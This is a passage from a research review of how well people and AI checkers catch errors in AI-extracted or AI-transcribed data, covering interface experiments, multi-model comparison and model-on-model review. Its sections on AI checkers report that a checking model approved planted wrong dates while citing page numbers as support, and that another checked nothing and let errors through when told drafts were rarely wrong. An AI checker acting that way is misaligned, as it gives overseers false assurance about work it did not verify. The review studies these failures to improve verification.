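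These figures also show roughly how much human review improved the tool's output. On basic tasks, such as finding the date of an operation, the tool alone had an error rate of 3.5%, which fell to 1.1% with human review. On advanced tasks, such as identifying complications after surgery, the rate fell from 7.4% to 4.4%. Human review therefore removed about 69% of the errors on basic tasks but only about 40% on advanced ones, which require interpreting several entries together. Reconstructing a tenant's debts from scattered entries in an account book is closer to the advanced tasks.

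## Which interface features lead users to check, and which lead them to accept?

People catch more errors when a tool shows them passages from the source than when it shows them an AI's explanation of the answer. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026). Participants who saw explanations worked fastest and felt as confident as the other participants, but they appear to have accepted about 60% of the wrong answers.

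### The article, three passages or an explanation

The 162 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific. They judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three general-audience articles about threatened animals. Each article had five fields, such as the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding, so each person judged 15 answers. On average, 30% were wrong. For an article about protecting the capercaillie, a large grouse, the right location was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada.

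The language model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers prompted it to write plausible wrong ones. They edited these to match the correct answers in format and detail, so that nobody could spot them by their style.

They then randomly assigned 54 people to each of three kinds of evidence:

- the full article as a PDF, which participants could search
- the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer and the name of its field
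- a language model's explanation of the answer.

The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (when judged correctly) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
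| Right answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are a derivation from the rows above them, not figures that Irons and colleagues report. Let *a* be the right answers that people accepted and *b* the wrong answers that they accepted, both as shares of all answers. If 30% of the answers were wrong, people correctly rejected 0.3 − *b*, so:

a + b = acceptance

a + 0.3 − b = accuracy

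Subtracting the second line from the first gives b = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 2. For the explanation group, b is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 2 ≈ 0.179, which is 0.179 / 0.3 ≈ 60% of the wrong answers.

The researchers' own analysis of the wrong answers fits this order. The explanation group did significantly worse on them than either other group, trailing the PDF group by 1.18 standard deviations and the passages group by 1.78.

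Total accuracy hid most of this. The three groups' scores were close enough that the differences could be chance, because the people who saw explanations made up for the errors they missed by rejecting hardly any right answers. In signal detection theory terms, the derived rates imply a sensitivity of about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanations, so the groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. But the criterion, or how much evidence people needed before they rejected an answer, was about 0.3 with the article, 0.1 with the passages and 1.2 with the explanations. These values are rough because they come from group averages.

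A more accurate extraction tool would make the problem even harder to see. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would be about 90% with the article, 84% with the passages and 95% with the explanations. A team that compared the three interfaces by accuracy would choose the explanations, although someone who accepted every answer without looking would also score 95%.

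Participants' confidence barely reflected the difference, averaging between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in every group. People who saw explanations trusted them as much as the PDF group trusted the article (5.7 out of 7 for both). They also put more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers (5.4, compared with 4.1 in the PDF group).

### How far the 60% applies

The figure partly reflects how the researchers produced the explanations. They prompted the language model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. But they had told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, so people often mistook a defence of the answer for a check. A model prompted to look for errors would probably mislead them less, but a historian who asks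 a chatbot to justify its reading of a letter is likely to get something similar to what these participants saw.

The explanation group also had no article to check. In a real tool, some users who doubted an explanation would open the source. The participants were paid members of the public with no stake in the data, and Irons and colleagues suggest that professional curators might be less inclined to accept the explanations.

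The experiment shows what people do once they have the evidence open. The researchers discarded a participant's answers on an article if they were in the PDF group and never opened the PDF, or were in another group and opened the evidence for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced participants who lost two or more articles this way. Since people rarely open sources when nobody asks them to, the full PDF might do worse in ordinary use than it did here.

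Accuracy was similar with all three kinds of evidence when the answer was a location or the technology used. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, the PDF group was more accurate than the explanation group. It also scored higher than the passages group, though that difference could be due to chance. The passages group, who saw only three paragraphs, rejected more of these answers, perhaps because they could not find all the evidence needed to confirm them.

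These results fit the hypothesis that a feature helps when it makes checking easier and harms when it gives users a conclusion. The passages cut the time per answer by 28% without a clear loss of accuracy, while the explanations presented a conclusion. Other experiments support the claim about conclusions better than the claim about checking.

### Source links against explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations separately. Their 308 US participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI that was right four times and wrong four times. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to web pages, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search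 the web themselves.

| Participants agreed with Theta when it was | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

With neither feature, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors sounded plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. People rated the justification at about 5.5 out of 7 in both cases, so they could not tell a good one from a bad one.

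Links alone made people agree with Theta more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Adding an explanation cancelled most of this benefit. With both features, people accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, almost as many as with neither.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people opened at least one link for a wrong answer, they still agreed with Theta 63% of the time, even though the linked pages tended to be accurate and relevant. The figure was 76% when they opened none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Each link led to a whole page, where the reader had to find the relevant fact. A provenance link to one line of a document would remove that step.

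Links may also reassure people who don't open them. When Theta was wrong, participants' average confidence in their own answers, whether or not they agreed with Theta, was 4.9 out of 7 with neither feature and 5.4 with links. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

Explanations occasionally exposed an error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, an explanation plausibly helps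 when it contains something a reader can check on the spot. Readers would get fewer such clues from a model that rarely contradicts itself.

### Highlights that make checking faster and worse

Highlighting the relevant text should make checking easier without suggesting a conclusion. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoT* with 63 university students, who each judged ten AI answers to mathematical word problems and questions about short passages. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw coloured highlights linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question or passage, while the other saw the same text without highlights. Everyone had at most two minutes per answer.

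The highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds, and students accepted 84% of the right answers instead of 79%. But they caught only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% without highlights.

This is probably because the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights. The highlights showed which facts it had used, but not whether it had reasoned correctly or ignored something important. A student who saw matching colours in the question and the answer could easily mistake the match for proof that the answer was correct. A researcher could make the same mistake when a tool copies a wage from the wrong column of a ledger, because the highlight would lead to a number that is in the ledger.

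Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI answers are usually right, so highlights should still improve users' overall accuracy. If 5% of answers were wrong, users would be 83% accurate with highlights and 79% without, based on their figures. In a research dataset, though, missing an error is usually worse than rejecting a right value, because the error goes into the analysis, while a wrong rejection usually just means looking at the page again.

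This result qualifies the first half of the hypothesis. Making an answer easier to check helps when the evidence could contradict it. In the CSIRO experiment, a word search took the three passages directly from the article, so a reader might find "Scotland" where the answer had "Alberta". The students' highlights marked points where the answer and the question agreed, so they drew attention away from whatever did not fit.

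### Links between claims and evidence

Finer-grained links to sources can also lower people's trust without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits a chatbot's answer into claims and matches them to claims in the source papers. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant claims that it leaves out.

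A red card, unlike an ordinary provenance link, could alert someone to a missed entry, such as Ed Hale in the guest-register example, but only if another AI process finds the entry first. When the researchers tested their extraction method on two sets of scientific texts, it recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims. The lower figure may partly reflect poor reference data, but users cannot assume that a page without red cards has no omissions.

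Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler interface. One text compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence showed the passage it came from. The experiment therefore compared detailed links with ordinary ones, and it doesn't show what happens without links.

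Average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface. Reliance was practically the same, at 0.75 and 0.73. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft people left unchanged:

reliance = 1 − edit distance / number of words in the longer text.

The edit distance counts added, deleted and replaced words, as the word error rate does. The researchers first removed common words such as "the" and reduced the rest to their basic forms. If the draft and the final text each had 160 remaining words, and someone had replaced 40 of the draft's words, reliance would be 1 − 40/160 = 0.75.

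How closely the submitted text matches the draft is a poor measure of overreliance, because it ignores whether the draft was right. Someone who verified every claim and found no errors would score 1, and so would someone who submitted the draft unread. One participant made no edits but had asked the chatbot questions to verify its responses. Someone who corrected only the one figure that mattered could still score 0.99. PaperTrail did not lead people to rewrite more, but those who used it may have checked more or caught more errors.

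Time pressure probably also limited what participants did. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each text, although the four papers were each 11 to 16 pages. PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". More than half the participants mentioned lack of time, and some found the screen cluttered. Participants rated PaperTrail as less usable than the simpler version.

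The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished. Some had rushed through without using the tools, some had typed gibberish, and some said the slow system had kept them from engaging with the information. These exclusions are reasonable in a test of an interface, but a real research team can't exclude members who rush. The remaining participants were probably more conscientious than typical users, and even they left about three quarters of the wording unchanged.

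### Confidence marks

People can read an AI's confidence marker as a verdict on the answer or as a guide to what needs checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found both readings. One said that a confidence level would help determine "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer, so they would not need to. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate.

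Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and came with one of these or with no indicator:

- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
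- icons for sources
- source icons with confident or hesitant wording.

The researchers assigned high or low confidence at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants who saw a confidence level rated accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence level therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, though neither had much effect.

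The choice of indicator mattered even less. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, but the difference disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust fell most when a highly confident answer turned out to be wrong. Participants could only look at a screenshot, so the experiment measured their beliefs but not whether they would have checked the answer.

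The closest test on transcription used speech. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) asked 36 native German speakers to correct transcripts made by Whisper, a speech-recognition program, while listening to the recordings. Each person used three versions of the screen. One had no marks, one had a wavy red underline beneath about 4% of the words, and one underlined between 13% and 21%. The underlined words were those with Whisper's lowest confidence scores.

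Participants reduced the word error rate by 47% when no words were underlined, 48% when a few were and 45% when many were, differences that could be due to chance. With a few underlines, the odds that someone would change an underlined error were 2.6 times the odds for one that wasn't underlined. The underlines may have drawn attention away from other errors, or the underlined errors may have been easier to notice anyway. With many underlines, there was no clear difference in the odds.

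Kuhn and colleagues examined nine speech-recognition systems, using the best possible confidence threshold for each transcript. Even so, about half of the errors had no mark, and about half of the marked words were right. The researchers could set these thresholds only because they already had the correct text. An archivist without it would have to guess the threshold and would probably do worse. The systems also left out 7,489 words, and marks of this kind cannot reveal a missed entry because a missing word has no confidence score.

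The test was harder than checking a manuscript in one respect, because participants had to edit as the recording played and could not replay the underlined words. A historian can study an underlined surname for as long as necessary. Kuhn and colleagues expect the marks to be ineffective for unhurried correction too, but they did not test that.

Confidence scores were more useful when they changed how the evidence was presented. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) had people check speech-recognition results by ear. Participants detected errors with 85% accuracy when only low-confidence words were slowed down, compared with 76% when all the playback was slowed. Selective slowing added about 7% to the time they took. Slower playback makes a doubtful word easier to hear, whereas an underline only shows where it is. The closest equivalent for a manuscript might be to enlarge the handwriting of each doubtful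 word as the reader reaches it.

### The page image beside the transcription

No experiment seems to have measured whether people catch more errors when the page image is next to the transcription. The case for putting it there is still strong, because a checker cannot confirm a reading without the image. It is less clear what else to put on the screen.

FromThePage uses several of these features. According to its *Make Transcription Easier with AI that Works for You*, users can lay the AI's text over the handwriting for help with difficult passages, or start from an AI draft in which emoji replace some low-confidence words. FromThePage tells users to review the draft against the image and then remove a warning at the top of the page. A robot icon marks any version that began as an AI draft. In August 2026, FromThePage added that it flags and logs every use of AI in transcriptions. These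 are the company's own descriptions, and they include no tests of how well the features work.

The emoji is the most promising of these features. Underlining a guess such as "Carter" can lead the reader to see "Carter" on the page, just as GPT-4's labels drew annotators towards its choices. FromThePage shows a confused face instead of the guess, so volunteers have to enter the correct text themselves and have no guess to accept. The drawbacks are that volunteers lose some guesses that were right, and that the emoji can appear only where the model has low confidence.

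The overlay is riskier. It makes the comparison quick because the reader's eyes hardly have to move, but seeing the AI's word together with the handwriting could make an ambiguous stroke look like whatever the AI suggested. The warning's weakness is that a volunteer can remove it without looking at the image.

For tables extracted from manuscripts, a provenance link has to lead to the handwriting. Many extraction workflows first transcribe the page and then take names and dates from the transcription. If the transcription has "Carter" instead of "Carver", a link from the table to the transcription will show the same wrong name and seem to confirm it.

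Showing only the relevant line would be fastest, but it would often hide something the checker needs, such as the entry that Mrs J Carver's ditto marks refer to. A better link would zoom in on her line and let the checker move to the rest of the page.

The Ed Hale case needs a display that starts from the page. On the page image, the tool could shade every name it had put into the table, so that unshaded names would stand out. The checker would then look for what the AI had not used, which reverses the usual purpose of highlighting. This display would not show whether the shaded names were right, and the students' results suggest that shading might make people less likely to check them.

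## Which ways of dividing the work between people and AI catch most errors?

A project can change who reads a source first or add another reader, whereas links, highlights and confidence marks all start from an AI tool's reading. The best protection probably comes from having a person and an AI tool read the source separately, then checking the source wherever they disagree, because this reveals any error that only one of them makes. Comparing extractions from several models takes far less work than a full human reading and still exposes many errors.

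No experiment seems to have compared all the main arrangements on the same documents, so this ranking is based on separate tests and on reasoning about which errors each arrangement would miss.

| Arrangement | What the person sees first | Errors that can pass | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, a person corrects | The AI's reading | Plausible misreadings, missed entries | Checking every line |
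| A person reads, then AI compares | The source | Errors both make, and objections the person wrongly dismisses | A full reading, plus the differences |
| A person and AI read separately, someone else settles | The source (reader) or both readings (settler) | Errors both make, and differences settled wrongly | A full reading, plus a second person's time |
| Several models read, a person sees disagreements | The marked words | Errors all the models make | Only the marked words |
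| One model checks another | Nothing, or the final text | Whatever the checking model misses or adds | Little or none |

### The AI drafts and a person corrects

Correcting a draft is the fastest way to have a person look at every line. Two medievalists who transcribed court records for *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* estimated that a fifteen-line case took at least an hour to transcribe and another fifteen minutes to check. If an AI draft takes as long to check as a colleague's work, correcting it takes about a quarter of the time needed to transcribe the case from scratch.

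The weakness is that people see the AI's answer before they have one of their own. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a related experiment, for which researchers recruited 312 people to make numerical estimates. Participants saw a possibly misleading number either before or after the relevant information. When the number came first, their estimates were on average 51% of the way from that number to the true value, compared with 68% when it came last. The number did not come from an AI tool, but a surname suggested by one could influence a reader similarly.

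A tool can give people fewer doubtful answers to accept by leaving gaps where it is unsure. Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026), in *FlowExtract*, describe a program that turns factory maintenance flowcharts into data and draws a connection only where it detects an arrowhead. About 85% of the connections it drew were right, but it found only 55% of the real ones. They argue that people are better at filling gaps in a reliable extraction than at spotting errors in plausible output.

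They did not test this on people, and one experiment suggests the opposite. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 51% of the errors where the AI had reported something that was not there, but only 40% of those where it had missed something. Whether a gap helps probably depends on how visible it is. An empty surname cell is easy to see, but Ed Hale's missing row in the guest-register example leaves no empty cell.

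### A person reads first

Cognitive forcing means making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer, or otherwise interrupting them before they accept it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. The same paper notes that people in the 2021 study often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

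Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A reader who quickly guesses a surname might likewise drop the guess after seeing the AI's version.

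For a transcription, full cognitive forcing means transcribing the page by hand, which loses most of the time the AI would have saved. A faster version would hide only the names and figures that matter to the argument, and the historian would read those from the page before seeing the AI's transcription of them. Nobody appears to have tested this on manuscripts.

In some projects, people already do the whole extraction before AI checks it. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, people extracted 2,507 comparisons between computing methods from 268 papers. GPT-4 then went through each paper, located the relevant tables, gathered the evidence for each comparison and marked whether it agreed with the human entry. A person settled every disagreement. The paper does not report how many errors this found, so it is not evidence that the arrangement works.

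FromThePage's *We Thought This Transcriber Was a Bot* (2026) describes what led the transcription company to consider something similar. An institution had asked whether the company was secretly testing AI on its collection, because one volunteer's work looked machine-made. The volunteer turned out to be a person who spent up to 35 minutes on a page, working out the handwriting letter by letter. Each letter was plausible, but the sentences often made little sense.

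FromThePage now suggests comparing volunteers' transcriptions with an AI version and sending the pages where the two differ most to a reviewer. The Library of Virginia told the company that it was not especially comfortable offering AI drafts to volunteers, but was intrigued by using AI after the volunteers had finished. Comparing the versions afterwards keeps the AI from influencing the volunteer's reading and can also expose the volunteer's mistakes.

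A signal for whole pages would pick out the letter-by-letter transcriptions, but it would miss a page where the volunteer wrote "Carter" for "Carver" and got everything else right. To catch that error, the software has to show every difference between the two versions.

The person also has to take the AI's objections seriously. The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, but they revised only 17% of them when the AI was right and 21% when the researchers had planted an error. Whether the AI was correct made little difference. A volunteer who has spent half an hour on a page may be equally reluctant to give up a reading.

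### A person and an AI read separately

Having someone else resolve the differences avoids that problem. In systematic reviews, two people normally extract the same data. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that an AI tool replace the second person, who would reconcile the differences instead. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found that GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of items and got 5.2% wrong, and supports a similar use of AI.

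How much this helps depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes. Say the person gets 10% of entries wrong and the AI 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

of entries. If the person also makes every mistake that the AI makes, both will be wrong on 5%, ten times as many. Two people who extract the same data can be some way from independent, as the errors left in the medical students' compared tables suggested.

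A person and a language model may make fewer of the same errors than two people do, because models tend to substitute likelier wording while people make more mechanical slips. But nobody seems to have counted how often a historian and a model misread the same manuscript word in the same way. For example, both could easily transcribe "Mooss" as "Moose".

Separate readings are also the best protection against missed entries. If the person lists Ed Hale and the AI does not, the two tables have different numbers of rows, and somebody has to find out why. A person who starts from the AI's table has no second table to compare it with, and has to notice unprompted that Ed Hale is missing.

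Whoever settles differences between the readings should check the source page, preferably without knowing which reading came from the AI. The adjudicators who compared Claude's checked tables with human ones worked this way. Without these precautions, someone who trusts the AI could choose its reading every time, and the careful first reading would be wasted.

### Three models and 139 errors

Most projects cannot pay for a full human reading of ten thousand pages. *When Models Disagree* shows how much a project can achieve without one. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed 10,060 words of English handwriting and made 139 errors, not counting capitalization and punctuation. Humphries then had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe the same images, and software marked for review every place where either of them differed from Gemini 3 Pro.

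There were 374 such places, and 106 of them contained real errors:

- recall (share of errors marked) = 106/139 ≈ 76%
- precision (share of marked places with an error) = 106/374 ≈ 28%
- errors left unmarked = 139 − 106 = 33.

The marked places made up about 4% of the text and were over 80 times as likely to contain an error as the rest, where about one word in 290 was wrong. Correcting the 106 errors lowered the word error rate from 1.33% to 0.33%. The strict rate, which counts capitals and punctuation, fell only from 4.42% to 3.53%.

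Humphries reports that a person needs only a few seconds to judge each place when the screen marks it in both the transcription and the image. Even at ten seconds each, the 374 places in the fifty-page collection would take about an hour. A historian copying the method would also need software to overlay the results and paid access to two companies' models.

The comparison exposed 76% of the errors, so a reviewer could catch no more than that. The reviewer also has to judge 268 places where Gemini 3 Pro was right. A reviewer who judged 95% of the places correctly would miss about five of the 106 exposed errors and replace about 13 correct readings with wrong ones. About 52 errors would then remain, more than the 33 a perfect reviewer would leave but still far fewer than the original 139.

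The remaining 33 were words that all three models got wrong in the same way. About a third were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" for the writer's "Mooss". Humphries thinks all the models replaced these old spellings because they were so improbable given the models' training data. Another third involved page numbers and damaged words. The rest were three misread dates or numbers, two small insertions and five deletions.

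Humphries says that none of these errors would change the meaning. That seems fair for most of them, but a misread date can matter a lot to someone reconstructing a journey. A later reader also has little chance of noticing the three wrong dates or numbers.

A review limited to the marked places can't find any of the 33. The marks may also make them harder to find, because unmarked text starts to look verified. Humphries suggests that users can skim text on which the models agree, but a skimming reader is unlikely to notice that "Moose" should have another "s". The underlines in the speech-transcript experiment may have drawn attention away from other errors in the same way.

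Ordinary review of some unflagged text would partly make up for this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for US food-benefit payments. If AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions would reach their target by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 25 if they also kept some ordinary review. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but in archives too, only ordinary review can find errors in text that nobody flagged.

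Humphries's result comes from one English-language collection, and Humphries builds ArchivePearl, the program that offers this comparison. ArchivePearl runs on a cost-recovery basis through Wilfrid Laurier University, so there is no obvious profit motive. An independent test would still be valuable and should include other languages. One reader who works with Polish handwriting commented that no other model could match Gemini on it, leaving only two versions of Gemini to compare.

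Comparing two models' outputs can also produce too many flags. Brumfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Help With Boring Forms?*, ran two models on three sample cards of data from engineering drawings, planning to have volunteers settle disagreements. Both models did well, but they differed somewhere on every card, so flagging every card with a difference would have flagged all three. Brumfield suggests leaving out fields such as the drawing's scale if the project doesn't need them. Marking individual words or cells, as Humphries did, also keeps the work manageable.

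### Why models make the same mistakes

The number of errors that two models share depends on how accurate they are and how far their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relationship for models that judge whether claims are true. Applied to transcription, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of words that each model misreads, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Then:

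share of words both misread = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each misread 2% of words and their errors are unrelated, both would misread the same word about 4 times in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 63. When errors are this rare, nearly all the shared ones come from the correlation. Comparing the two readings would still catch some of them, because two models can misread the same word differently.

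Humphries chose models from different developers, hoping they would have different blind spots. Gorbett and colleagues found that this helped less than one might expect. They tested 15 openly available models, using two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family.

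Choosing a second model from a different developer might matter more for transcription. The models in that study made many errors, so correlation accounted for only about half of the false claims that both accepted. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce the shared errors from 63 to 43. The reduction would be worthwhile if the second model was not much worse at reading the handwriting.

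Better models may also share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two studies of data extraction from medical articles fit this pattern. In one, Helms Andersen and colleagues used tools from 2024 and found that Elicit made 10 errors and GPT-4o made 14 on the same 90 items. Only one error was identical, so comparing the two tools' answers would have exposed all the others.

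In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each fill in 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people. Their results table implies that GPT-5.2 was wrong or incomplete on 56 fields. On 27 of these, Gemini gave the same incomplete answer, so comparing the models would have exposed at most 29, or about half. An answer that gave a count without its percentage was scored as incomplete, and this strictness partly explains the difference from the older study.

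According to the abstract, at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields, but the table adds up to only 339. Even the correct total would not show what a reviewer could catch, since a reviewer who sees two matching answers has no reason to look further.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the task involves interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the difficulties pupils showed in 100 items from mathematics tutoring conversations. The models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. Similarly, if a historian has three models sort petitions by complaint, all three could give the same answer and a specialist could still reject it.

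Running one model several times is a cheaper alternative. Brumfield noticed that repeated runs sometimes gave different answers for hard-to-read fields such as names, and suggested using this variation to measure uncertainty. This can work only if the model's settings let its answers vary, and a stable answer may still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 per case, and concluded that a model's agreement with itself is not, on its own, a reliable measure of confidence.

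Another check is to ask a model about contradictory readings separately. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so this check can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. In the models' text answers, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes. One could also ask whether a word reads "Moose" and then, in a new session, whether it reads "Mooss". But a model that confidently prefers the wrong spelling would pass this test.

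### One model checks another

Having a second model check the first one's work saves the most human time, but it is the riskiest arrangement if nobody tests the checker. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and urban planning. They had planted errors in the table, including wrong publication dates, swapped columns and sentences that did not belong. Claude caught 2 of the 39 errors. It approved nine of the ten wrong dates and cited page numbers as confirmation for many cells that were in the wrong place.

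The 5% catch rate is a poor guide to what a checking model can do now, because the test took place in autumn 2024 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models. The researchers also kept their method deliberately simple, giving Claude five documents at once and a single prompt for the whole table.

The closest newer test found that a current model checks figures very well when it looks them up in the source. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from companies' financial filings. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. Claude could look up one line of a filing at a time. When it had to look up all nine figures, it caught the error in all 25 faulty briefs.

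When Claude could choose how much to check, its choice depended on what Lijo had told it about the drafts. In one experiment, 12 of 40 briefs contained an error. Claude let none through when it was told the true error rate of 30%, but when it was told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing and let nine through. Instructing Claude to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped.

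Claude was partly following instructions, because Lijo had set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, and at a 3% error rate those penalties made a full check not worthwhile. The study is also small and covers only one checking model. Still, an archive that tells a checking model "this transcription is 98% accurate" might get less checking, much as people miss more errors when they know errors are rare. It would be safer to leave the figure out and require the model to compare every line with the image.

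Models have more trouble detecting omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI configurations and reviewing tools. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure. A model that has the source should do better than one that has only the finished paper, but missed entries are still the first error to test for.

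A second model can also overwhelm the person with comments. Litvak counted 512 comments from GPT-5.5 on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and did not check how many of the others were justified. Running the same models three times found no further errors, so extra checks helped only when they came from a different system.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of AI reviews on 150 errors planted in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That combination was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Song could not verify some of the records of Claude's reviews.

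Letting a second model rewrite the text is worse than having it flag problems. Humphries used to give a second model the image and the first model's transcription and ask for corrections. This worked with older models, but Humphries found that recent ones introduce about as many errors as they fix.

AI correction can reduce the number of errors in a text but make the remaining ones harder to notice. In the first four lines of the medieval court roll, a specialised program made ten errors, nine of them visible as odd spellings or nonsense. Gemini 3 Pro, which corrected the text without seeing the image, reduced the total to four, but three of those were plausible Latin or a missing word, so a reader would have no reason to check the roll. In one place, Gemini changed a word that the program had read correctly and that was especially clear in the manuscript. *Democratizing the medieval English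 legal tradition* advises users to keep the uncorrected version beside the corrected one.

Flagging a disagreement lets a person see that two readings exist. Fully automatic systems lose this advantage. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that compares several models' transcriptions, accepts those that largely agree and sends the rest to a stronger model. That makes sense for millions of pages that nobody will check, but a scholar who quotes from one of them still needs to look at the page image.

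Using the stronger model from the start is sometimes better. In Lijo's test, no errors got through whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the briefs alone or reviewed briefs written by a small model, but the review method cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

### Planted errors

A project can find out how well its own checkers work by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Suppose that someone plants 40 errors in a table, and the checker finds 30 of them along with 60 real ones. The catch rate for planted errors is 30/40 = 75%. If the real errors are equally easy to find, the table originally had about

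60 / 0.75 = 80

of them, and about 20 remain.

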